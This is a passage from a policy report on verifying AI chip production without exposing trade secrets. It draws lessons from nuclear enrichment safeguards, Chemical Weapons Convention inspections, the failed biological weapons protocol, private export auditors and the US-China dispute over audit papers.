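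The negotiations were hard even among allies. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disagreements, particularly over access, had already delayed a standard approach by more than a decade. In late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would agree terms for Almelo without them. The three countries shared the centrifuge technology, so anything one country showed the inspectors would expose the others' secrets. TSMC and Nvidia would be in a similar position if an inspector asked about the yield of Nvidia's chips.

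### Screens at Resende

Brazil's navy developed the centrifuges for the country's uranium enrichment plant at Resende. In 2004, before the plant opened, Brazil put panels around the centrifuges and refused to let IAEA inspectors look behind them. Brazilian officials said the design was more efficient than foreign ones, and argued that inspectors could do their job by measuring the uranium that went in and came out. Some American analysts suspected that the panels hid a resemblance to URENCO's machines, but nobody has proved it.

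The two sides reached a settlement that November. Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but gave inspectors a better view of the pipes and valves around them. Uranium has to pass through a pipe to reach or leave a centrifuge, so undeclared connections would be hard to hide. But inspectors can learn less from the pipes about how much the machines can enrich. If an operator understates the plant's capacity, it can use the surplus for undeclared production.

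A foundry could cover its most sensitive machines in the same way and let inspectors watch the wafers going in and out. This would protect the kind of know-how involved in the Tokyo Electron case. The verifier could still count the wafers, but would find it harder to check how many the factory could have made.

### Declarations lodged before a visit

In a "mailbox" system, the plant operator enters what it received, produced and shipped into a secure computer every day. Inspectors arrive at random times and compare the latest entries with what they find, so the operator has to commit to its figures without knowing which days will be checked. Fuel factories and similar plants had used such systems for about two decades when Boyer and colleagues proposed using them to detect undeclared production at centrifuge plants.

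The operator also has to keep each cylinder on site for a while so that inspectors have a chance to measure it. Boyer and colleagues calculated how long this would take at a plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, if inspectors wanted a 50 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235:

| Random inspections per year | Days each cylinder must stay on site |
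|---|---|
| 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 14 |
| 18 | 11 |

They thought 10 to 14 inspections would be tolerable for both sides.

To detect undeclared feed, inspectors have to arrive while the extra cylinders are attached. In the paper's example, an operator secretly uses a fifth of the plant's capacity and needs 19 days to make 75 kilograms. If it avoids the two weeks of the annual stocktaking, it has 351 days to choose from. The chance that at least one of *r* random inspections falls on one of those 19 days is:

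**1 − (1 − 19/351)^r**

Thirteen inspections give a just over 50 per cent chance of catching the operator. An operator that used the whole plant would need only about four days, which would cut the chance to 14 per cent. Boyer and colleagues thought an operator was unlikely to do this. They also suggested placing cameras where cylinders are attached, to catch staff removing a cylinder after the inspectors announced themselves.

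With the mailbox, operators handed over detailed daily records and lost the freedom to ship immediately. In return, they could avoid constant supervision and, under this proposal, scheduled monthly inspections. Inspectors gave up complete coverage, and delegates at the URENCO conference disagreed over whether random checks on part of the uranium were worth as much as scheduled checks on all of it. The mailbox also had a weakness unrelated to secrecy. Uranium cylinders had no standard unique identification, so inspectors could count the attached cylinders but not confirm that they were the declared ones, according to *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021).

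Vial and colleagues describe a newer system at Georges Besse II, a large French enrichment plant. The plant's own scales weigh the cylinders as they fill and empty. The operator sends the readings to the inspectors' computers only every ten minutes, because more frequent data could reveal commercial information and technical details of the centrifuges. A one-way connection prevents malicious software from travelling back into the plant. The IAEA adopted the system in November 2020 and cut its inspection days there by 60 per cent. It still makes unannounced visits to confirm that the data are genuine.

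A mailbox could also help detect false yields at chip factories. The foundry would submit the test results for every wafer before cutting any of them, and the verifier would then retest some wafers chosen at random. In the earlier example, the foundry declared 42 good dies per wafer when the true average was 45. If it had understated every wafer by the same amount, retesting a handful would expose the lie. If it had instead declared 67 normal wafers out of 1,000 to be complete failures, retesting ten wafers would give the verifier a 50 per cent chance of finding one of them, and retesting 45 would give it a chance of more than 95 per cent.

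The foundry would have to hold its wafers until the verifier had chosen which ones to retest, and the verifier would have to make sure nobody swapped dies afterwards. The verifier would also learn the yield of every wafer it tested, though a cryptographic mailbox could keep the other results hidden. That is still a lot to ask of a foundry, but the verifier would need to retest less than 5 per cent of the wafers.

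### Complaints and leaks

The IAEA has a good reputation for keeping secrets. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, found that alleged cases of staff misconduct had been few and not very significant. Greco was more concerned that strict secrecy could make the public less confident that safeguards worked.

Operators still had complaints. Unlike employees of Euratom and the enrichment companies, IAEA employees did not need security clearance from their host country, and some delegates at the URENCO conference asked how they could trust them with sensitive information. Many also opposed automatically sending monitoring data to Vienna, where people unknown to the host country might see it.

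The most damaging known leak of centrifuge designs came from inside the industry. Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the 1970s and took URENCO designs to Pakistan, which used them to build its own enrichment plant. Governments have also used inspections to spy. In 1999 US officials acknowledged that American intelligence had used a UN weapons inspection body in Iraq, separate from the IAEA, to listen to Iraqi military communications. This is a more worrying precedent for an agreement between the United States and China than anything known about IAEA inspectors.

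The IAEA's record may also be less reassuring for chipmakers than it seems, because a leaked yield figure may leave no trace, unlike a stolen centrifuge design, which can be recognised in someone else's machine.

### Open accounts and treaty obligations

The compromises at enrichment plants mostly concealed machines, while the IAEA still sees the accounts in full. Under INFCIRC/153, plants keep records of every batch for at least five years, and governments report changes in stock every month. Enrichment companies could accept this because knowing how much uranium a plant processed doesn't tell a rival how to build a better centrifuge. A chip factory's accounts, however, contain its yield and its customers' orders. The French solution of sharing data less often would not help much, because a quarterly total of wafers and good dies still gives the average yield.

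Treaties also obliged governments to accept inspection. Brazil could bargain over the panels at Resende, but it had already accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. If a government blocks verification, the IAEA's board can demand that it act without delay and can report it to the UN Security Council. The dispute over Almelo lasted a long time even though such obligations existed. No treaty obliges Taiwan or South Korea to let anyone verify chip production, so TSMC and SK Hynix can refuse without putting their governments in breach.

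## What did chemical and drug companies accept, and what did they refuse?

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. It took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Its rules are the same for every member, unlike those for nuclear inspection, and they open thousands of ordinary factories to inspectors. Chemical companies helped shape those rules. Negotiators later tried to write similar rules for biological weapons that would have affected drug companies, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, citing the risk to trade secrets as one reason.

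### What chemical companies declare

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a paper for the US Congress, gives the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint-pen ink that can be turned into mustard agent in one step. The treaty therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk.

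| Category | What companies report each year | Reporting threshold | Notice before a routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and their final ingredients | Production, use, acquisition and trade | 100 grams | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2: other key ingredients with some commercial use | Production, processing, consumption and trade | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3: ingredients that industry uses in large amounts | Production and trade | 30 tonnes | 120 hours |
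| Other organic chemicals | Production | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some types | 120 hours |

Companies submit declarations to their own government, which sends them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A Schedule 3 plant can give its output as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. The declarations include neither the plant's yield nor the names of its customers.

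They can leave this out because inspectors are mainly looking for a product that should not be there. A pesticide factory can show that it isn't making nerve agent without revealing how efficiently it makes pesticide. AI chips are legal products, and a verifier would want to know how many a factory made, which is much closer to what the company wants to hide.

### Rules for keeping secrets

The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows the OPCW to require only the minimum information it needs, and gives staff access only if their work requires it. As far as possible, staff must store data in a form that doesn't directly identify the factory. Plans, photographs and other documents that inspectors need only at one site can stay locked up there.

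The OPCW (2017) divides confidential information into three levels, and the government that provides it chooses the level. The highest level covers information that would cause serious damage if disclosed, including "a detailed list of customers, and individual quantities sold to them". In most inspections, the plant can keep such records on site and show them to inspectors only during the visit. A foundry's yield and customer list would presumably qualify for the same treatment.

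The declarations themselves are shared much more widely. The annex requires the OPCW to provide them routinely to all members, even those with the highest classification. Chemical companies could accept this because the declarations contain so little information. Under the same rule, the United States and China would receive each other's chip declarations, which would need far more detail to be reconciled.

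The penalties for leaks fall on individuals. OPCW staff must keep secrets even after they leave, and the Director-General can waive their legal immunity after a serious breach. But the organisation itself is not liable for leaks. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, American companies might instead want compensation from the US government, which would have to accept liability voluntarily.

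If a breach of confidentiality involves both a member state and the OPCW, the Confidentiality Commission considers the dispute. The OPCW (2016) reported that the commission, which then had 20 members, had not been called on to resolve a dispute since its creation in 1997. The commission still practises for one, and Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, described plans for a mock case with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

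### Managed access

The government and the OPCW negotiate a facility agreement for Schedule 1 plants and most Schedule 2 plants. The agreement sets out which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may see and how they may take samples. It is optional for other plants.

The treaty describes managed access in most detail for challenge inspections, which one member requests when it suspects another of a violation. The host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of entering them all. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their traces. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

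The restriction on analysis protects secrets especially well because inspectors learn only whether a sample contains a listed chemical, even though a laboratory instrument could identify much of what the plant makes. A chip verifier could likewise test a rejected die and learn only whether it works, though enough tests would still reveal the yield.

No member had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024, so governments have tried the full set of measures only in exercises.

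### Why chemical companies agreed

Part of the American chemical industry made chemical weapons during the First World War and later lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned their use. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange during the Vietnam War made companies more careful about their reputations. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, began to support negotiations for a complete ban. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the association's members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They also wanted to influence the treaty while they still could, and knew that opposing it would look bad.

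In 1989 some 400 delegates met in Canberra, Australia. They included representatives of about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity. An industry group then met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva and helped design the inspections. During the talks, governments also held trial inspections at working plants, which let companies see what a visitor might learn and how to prevent it.

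In 1991 the trade associations even asked for the rules to cover more plants. They proposed random inspections at any plant able to make chemical weapons or their ingredients, because the existing plan would have fallen mostly on Western companies. Negotiators widened the rules, though less than industry had suggested. The US government liked the idea at first, but then worried about exposing secret military sites. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, military secrets were a much greater problem in the talks than commercial ones.

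Staying outside the treaty would also have cost companies money. Three years after it took effect, members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and Schedule 3 exports to non-members required a certificate of peaceful use. The Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. The United States ratified the treaty on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. The Senate had set a condition that no sample taken in the country could go to a foreign laboratory for analysis.

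The Office of Technology Assessment considered some conflict between verification and trade secrets unavoidable. Inspection teams would include people from rival countries, who might be tempted to collect more than they needed. The damage would depend on how often inspectors visited, how much they already knew and whether anyone would pay for what they learned. But spies had many other ways to steal industrial secrets, so inspections might add only slightly to the threat, and companies could reduce the risk by preparing well. This argument also applies to manufacturing know-how at a chip factory, but it is less convincing for yields and customer orders, which a verifier might ask for in every declaration.

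### Inspections and leaks since 1997

The OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine (2015). It carried out another 1,682 from 2016 to 2024 (OPCW, 2025), for a total of at least 4,682. Inspections fell from 241 a year to about 80 during the pandemic and had recovered to 200 by 2024. Members have agreed to return to 241 in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*.

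Inspectors rarely visit most chemical plants. In 2024 the OPCW visited 42 of the 229 Schedule 2 sites open to inspection, but only 137 of the 4,441 plants in the "other" category. At that rate, one of these other plants would be visited about once every 32 years. If the OPCW's 200 annual inspections were divided among the fewer than two dozen advanced chip plants Shavit counted, each would get more than eight a year. Even under a much smaller inspectorate, chipmakers would therefore face a far heavier burden than most chemical companies do.

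The 2024 inspections recorded no "uncertainties", but 11 raised issues that needed further attention. In 108 of the 200 inspections, inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations. They made another three visits to plants that did not qualify for inspection but had been selected because of errors in their declarations. A chip verifier should also expect many honest mistakes.

There is no well-known case of an OPCW industry inspection leaking a company's trade secrets. The organisation's known security failures are more political. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers for trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network. In 2020 an internal investigation found that two former inspectors had broken confidentiality rules over the inquiry into an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Intruders also entered the secure area of the OPCW's headquarters in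 late 2021, although the OPCW (2023) says that members' confidential information remained protected. Current figures on AI chip production would be a more tempting target than a typical chemical plant's output figures, so the OPCW's good record with industry may not predict how well a chip inspectorate would protect secrets.

Companies have published little about their own experience. The International Council of Chemical Associations, the industry's global trade body, still supports the treaty, which suggests that its members find the burden tolerable. The *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), from Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, records five inspections in 2025, all without unresolved issues. The OPCW praised the sites' cooperation, but this is the inspectors' view rather than the companies', and a company might not know if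 an inspection had exposed a secret.

### When exports and imports disagree

The OPCW also compares what members say they exported with what their trading partners say they imported. This is the closest any treaty comes to the reconciliation a chip verifier would need. Each government declares its annual trade in every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, broken down by partner country. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that a discrepancy can arise when one country declares an export above the reporting threshold and the other declares no import, or when both declare the trade but their quantities differ by more than the threshold.

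Most of the larger declared transfers fail this test:

| Year of trade | Transfers above the threshold | With discrepancies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% |

Many discrepancies have innocent causes. A shipment may leave in December and arrive in January, or pass through a third country that one side mistakes for its origin or destination. Governments also have different rules about weak mixtures and small quantities. Britain has no minimum threshold for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, so its totals include small shipments that another country might leave out. Suppose ten British companies each export 10 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to separate importers in the same country. Britain declares 100 tonnes. If the other government collects figures only from importers that bought more than 30 tonnes, it declares nothing, and the OPCW sees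 a 100-tonne discrepancy although none of the chemical is missing.

Discrepancies appear in 70 per cent of these transfers, so finding one gives inspectors little reason to suspect diversion. The OPCW has been following up with governments, but the rate barely changed between 2019 and 2023.

Schedule 1 chemicals have a much better record. The sending and receiving governments must both notify the OPCW before each shipment and declare it again afterwards. For 2023, their declarations agreed on 28 of 29 transfers, and only the recipient reported the other. These shipments are easier to match because they are rare and tightly controlled. Even so, the contrast suggests that a chip verifier should ask sender and recipient to report each shipment under the same definitions, instead of comparing annual totals. This would make errors easier to find, but it would also reveal who bought what, which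 TSMC refused to tell Washington in 2021.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. By July 2001 they had a 218-page draft. More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part supported using it as the basis for a final agreement (Pearson, Dando and Sims, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, 2001). The United States then rejected the draft, and the negotiations broke down (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

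The US negotiator explained the decision to the other delegations in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001), arguing that the protocol would not catch cheats. Plants that make the ingredients of chemical weapons are fairly few and recognisable, he said, but almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors could visit only a small sample, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons.

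Mahley also thought visits would endanger trade secrets. Even a biological plant's overall capacity could reveal the size of its market and its potential profit, and the layout of its equipment could show what made it efficient. Companies could use the draft's protections to hide this information, but they could never be sure what an inspector might infer, and hiding too much might make an innocent company look guilty. Chipmakers could object to inspections on the same grounds.

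The government also feared exposing American research on defence against biological weapons, and it opposed some countries' demands to abolish export controls. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, including a small plant built to show how easily terrorists could make germs. Declarations and visits could have exposed such work, so the government had a strong reason to reject the protocol even if no company had complained.

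Pearson and colleagues consider the American reasons illogical and say some of the concerns have no basis in the draft. They point out that the United States submitted only 16 of more than 450 working papers during the talks, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. Their list of the American papers includes one on access and preventing abuse during investigations, but none mainly about trade secrets, though delegates could have objected in speeches instead. Two weeks before the rejection, former ambassador James Leonard told a congressional hearing that the protocol had flaws but would still make the United States safer, according to the introduction to Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*.

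Drug companies influenced the outcome. Their US trade association, PhRMA, had opposed routine visits to its members' plants, so the protocol lacked the industry support that helped the chemical treaty through the Senate. But trade secrets were probably not the decisive issue. If they had been, the United States could have demanded stronger protections. Instead, Mahley said that no changes would make the protocol work. The doubts about detection and the wish to protect biodefence research would have remained even if companies' secrets had been safe.

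### Which conditions hold for chipmakers?

| Condition | Chemical treaty | Biological protocol | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant plants are easy to identify | Mostly | No, according to the US government | Yes, for advanced factories that are not secret |
| Companies can show compliance without revealing their main secrets | Usually | Doubtful | Not if the verifier needs yields and customer orders |
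| Industry helped to design the rules and supported them | Yes | US drug companies opposed routine visits | No treaty talks have begun |
| Staying outside would hurt business | Yes, because of trade restrictions | Not to the same extent | Only if a treaty restricted trade with non-members |
| Companies could comply without losing important sales | Yes | Yes | Yes under a counting rule, but not under a tight production cap |

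Chip factories, like chemical plants, would be easy for a verifier to find, but an ordinary production figure can reveal as much about a chipmaker as about a drug company. Chipmakers also have more to lose than either industry. Chemical companies had stopped making the product that their treaty banned, while AI accelerators are a main source of profit for Nvidia and the memory makers. These companies might accept a count of their chips, but they would have good reason to fear that it would lead to a limit on sales.

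Governments could create some of the missing conditions. A rule denying non-members the foreign machines and software their foundries need would be a stronger incentive to join than the chemical treaty's trade restrictions. Trial inspections could begin before any treaty talks. A foundry could let a verifier check the records of a chip it no longer makes, since the yield data would have lost most of its commercial value. Both sides could then learn which figures the check required.

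## Could an independent auditor hold the data?

Listed chipmakers already show their confidential books to an accounting firm every year, and the firm publishes only its opinion on whether their financial statements are fair. A production auditor could likewise examine confidential figures on wafers and dies and give the verifier only a finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI developers, in which outside auditors check safety claims through "deep, secure access to non-public information".

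### How the audit would work

1. The verifier and the companies agree on what the auditor will count, how small a difference it may ignore and what it will report.
2. The foundry, memory makers, packaging firms and server makers open their ledgers for the period to the auditor.
3. The auditor visits each site, counts the stock and compares a random sample of entries with the actual wafers, dies and packages.
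4. It calculates a balance for each stage and reconciles each stage with the next.
5. It asks the companies to explain any difference and corrects honest mistakes.
6. It tells the verifier "balanced", "not balanced" or the size of the remaining gap.

In the earlier example, an auditor who saw the true test results would report a gap of 3,000 dies. The verifier could not calculate the yield from this unless it also knew how many wafers the foundry had processed.

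A finding of "balanced" reveals the least. "Not balanced" is hard to act on by itself, because it could mean ten missing dies or ten thousand, so the auditor should probably report the size of any gap above the agreed limit and the stage where it arose. The limit has to be low, because at 0.1 per cent the same foundry could lose 60 of its 60,000 dies, enough for 30 accelerators, without the auditor reporting anything. The auditor would also have to add up small gaps over time, in case they were always in the same direction.

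### What the auditor must see in a foundry

Besides the foundry's declarations, the auditor would need evidence from the factory itself:

| Evidence | What it could expose |
|---|---|
| Results for every die, taken directly from the testing machines | Good dies recorded as failures |
| Random wafers, tested again while the auditor watches | Altered test results |
| Rejected dies, in storage or during destruction | Good dies that left as scrap |
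| Records of the masks used on each wafer | AI wafers declared as phone processors |
| Stock counts, shipping records and exit checks | Wafers or dies that left without an entry |

Masks work like stencils, and each chip design needs its own set. The auditor would have to see mask records for every line able to make AI chips, though the foundry could replace non-AI customers' names with codes. The foundry could also hide its prices, machine settings and process recipes, which the auditor doesn't need for a count. But retesting wafers would require the designer's test program, so both Nvidia and TSMC would have to cooperate.

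The auditor's working papers (its notes, copied records and calculations) would contain the yield. If nobody else could read them, the verifier couldn't tell a careful audit from a dishonest one. The papers could stay locked up at the foundry, as some documents do in chemical inspections, and the verifier's staff could read a sample there. That would protect long documents fairly well, but a reader can memorise a yield figure. To protect the yield better, a second audit firm could repeat part of the work and report only whether it got the same result.

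### Private auditors for exported chips

Nobody audits chip production this way, but *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, written by Aarne and Grunewald for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes private auditors for chips that have left the factory. The auditors are meant to extend the reach of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 checks a year on the users of controlled goods.

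Under the proposal, the importer would have to hire a for-profit audit firm accredited by the bureau. The bureau would approve the firm's audit plan and could penalise the firm for failing to carry it out. It could make hiring an auditor a condition of an export licence, or waive the licence for importers that use an approved auditor. The auditor would report any evidence of a violation to the bureau.

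For AI chips, the auditor would mainly check who has them and whether anyone has moved them to a forbidden place. An inspector might visit a data centre, compare the number of servers with the number expected, and open a few chosen at random. Firms could also develop cheaper methods. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. They put the cost at $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' price.

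That is about $3,000 per inspection, which might pay for a short visit to a data centre but not for a team of engineers to retest wafers. Cost is still unlikely to be the main obstacle, because a budget a hundred times larger would be only 0.5 per cent of the chips' price.

Extending the scheme to foundries would require larger changes. An importer's duty to hire an auditor begins with a shipment of finished chips, and dies that a foundry has recorded as scrap never appear in such a shipment. The duty would have to fall on the foundry, perhaps as a new condition in the foundry due diligence rule, and cover approved designers such as Nvidia. A foundry auditor would also need access to the whole factory, because it would be looking for goods missing from the books, whereas export auditors would be responsible only for the goods they were hired to check.

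The choice of auditors would be narrower too. Aarne and Grunewald suggest the four largest accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV, chip manufacturers, or new specialist firms. A manufacturer could plausibly inspect its own products in a customer's data centre, but TSMC could not audit itself and would never let Samsung or Intel do it. An accounting firm would have to recruit chip engineers, many of whom would have worked for TSMC or one of its rivals.

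Even the simpler scheme for importers does not exist yet. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), another IAPS report, notes that as of July the United States had no system for accrediting such auditors. The government had requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar thinks this would not fully make up for its shortage of resources. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three employees could set up their programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. Avellar also discusses video inspection, which costs less than a visit but is easier to fake, for instance with AI-generated footage, so a foundry auditor should not rely on it alone.

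### Laboratories that test the H200

The United States already relies on private inspectors for one check on AI chips, the laboratory tests that the January 2026 rule requires before H200s and similar chips go to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the laboratory to have its headquarters in the United States and to do the testing there. No company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo may control the laboratory. The laboratory may not own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, or gain anything from the export except its fee.

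The laboratory chooses the sample itself so that an exporter can't set aside a few slower chips for testing. It measures processing performance, memory capacity and the speed of the chip's connections, and certifies that they do not exceed the figures in the licence application. It doesn't count the chips the factory made or compare the shipment with any production record.

The exporter selects the laboratory, receives the certificate and passes it to the bureau. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. The laboratory's clients then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another laboratory, so an exporter has some reason to avoid one with a poor reputation. But the rule does not require a second laboratory to repeat the tests, and a laboratory that wants more work still has to please exporters.

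### What happens when the audited company pays

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines this conflict of interest in Gujarat, India, where factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

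The regulator considered the audit reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them, although the existing rules looked strict. An audit firm could serve the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports.

The two-year experiment covered all 473 factories subject to these private audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a different system:

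- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to do so. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported higher pollution at the factories in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad firms with good ones. The factories in the new system responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

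The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, for example, an audit firm would profit from a reputation for leniency even with some repeat visits. The researchers also caution that the results may not hold in other industries.

Even so, the experiment is good evidence against letting a foundry choose its auditor. The export-auditor proposal gives the bureau more control than Gujarat's regulator exercised, but the importer would still hire the auditor. For chip production, the verifier should assign the auditor and pay it from a common fund. Chipmakers could contribute a flat fee per factory, because a fee based on output would reveal that output to whoever ran the fund.

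Repeat checks should work better on wafers than on pollution, because a factory's emissions can change between visits, while a stored wafer should give nearly the same result when retested. But the checks would have to be more frequent. If checkers repeat the tests for 20 per cent of reports and always recognise a false one, an auditor that falsifies four quarterly reports has a 41 per cent chance of escaping detection (0.8⁴). To have a 95 per cent chance of catching it within the year, they would have to repeat the tests for about 53 per cent of reports.

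Random assignment would be harder to copy because perhaps only a handful of firms could learn to audit an advanced chip plant, whereas Gujarat had 34 audit firms in the experiment's second year. Changing auditors makes them less likely to grow close to the company, but it also lets more people learn its secrets. If four firms took turns at TSMC for three years each, all four would know something about its yields by the tenth year.

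### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

The United States and China have already disputed who may look at an auditor's working papers. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Most countries agreed to let it inspect their firms, but China did not. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022), China restricted access to audit papers in 2009 on national security grounds. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and started trial inspections in 2016, but the PCAOB soon decided that it was not getting enough access.

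A law Congress passed in 2020 broke the deadlock over inspecting auditors in China. It would ban US trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies, worth around $1.3 trillion, were listed on American exchanges. In August 2022, China signed an agreement to allow the inspections.

The PCAOB (2022) set three conditions for complete access. It had to be able to choose the firms and audits without consulting Chinese authorities, see complete working papers and keep what it needed, and question anyone involved in an audit. It then sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. It deliberately included types of companies that China had previously placed off limits. That December, the PCAOB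 announced that it had received everything it asked for.

The agreement also made a concession to secrecy. *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection*, a summary by the law firm Miller Canfield, reports that inspectors could see every document without redactions but had to read some restricted data, such as personal information, under "view only" arrangements. The governments did not release the text, reportedly at China's request, and described it differently. American officials said inspectors would have direct access to staff, while China's securities regulator said Chinese authorities would hand over the documents and take part in the interviews.

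The arrangement has lasted, though US officials are suspicious of it again. In January 2026 the PCAOB published a new inspection report on KPMG's Hong Kong firm (PCAOB, 2026). Two weeks later Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told senators that oversight of Chinese auditors would be one of the main issues for the PCAOB's new leaders (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). The new leaders would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026).

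In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of China's securities regulator and a deputy finance minister (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that this was the first mainland visit by a head of the PCAOB. The American side repeated that it would not lower its standards in China, and cooperation still depends on continued full access.

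China eventually let American officials read papers it had called sensitive, which is the most encouraging part of this history for a chip verifier. But it took nearly 20 years, and China gave in only when its companies were about to lose access to American investors. The inspections also go in one direction. In a chip agreement, Chinese officials would want to examine the audit of TSMC, and China can't threaten TSMC with a stock-market ban. The papers would be more sensitive too, because much of what a financial auditor checks ends up in published accounts, whereas a foundry never intends to publish its yields.

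### Shallow audits, leaks and single failures

Better incentives do not guarantee a thorough audit. Carlson and Huneke's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* discusses a 2024 Senate report on American chips in Russian weapons, in which an audit official described checks on chip distributors as "not difficult" and "scripted". Carlson and Huneke also warn against relying on customers' written promises, because smugglers will sign them too. They propose concentrating audits on the riskiest companies and checking those companies' statements against independent data. In a foundry, that would mean retesting wafers and counting rejects instead of checking that the paperwork is complete.

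Leaks are a serious risk because one auditor could know the figures of TSMC, Samsung and the memory makers. Large accounting firms also sell advice, sometimes to their audit clients' competitors. In 2023 it emerged that a partner at PwC's Australian firm had shared confidential government tax plans, which colleagues then used to win business. The verifier should therefore bar a production auditor from consulting for chip companies or their large customers.

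The auditor could also divide the work among teams. One team would check the foundry's yield and pass on only the number of dies shipped. Another would do the same at the packaging firm, and a small central group would compare the shipments. No team would know every secret, and the central group would never see a yield. The foundry team could still leak the yield or take a bribe to approve a false one.

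If everyone relies on one auditor, a single bribe, hack or mistake can make the whole system worthless, and the verifier may never find out. The best protection is for a second firm to repeat some of the checks, provided nobody knows in advance which reports it will choose. That is hard to keep secret. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after staff obtained stolen information about which of its audits the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, would inspect, and altered past audit work. The verifier could avoid having a secret to protect by selecting reports at random after the auditor has submitted them and can no longer change them. Cryptography might remove the need for one party to hold all the figures, but someone would still have to check that the figures were true.

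### Whom would Washington and Beijing both trust?

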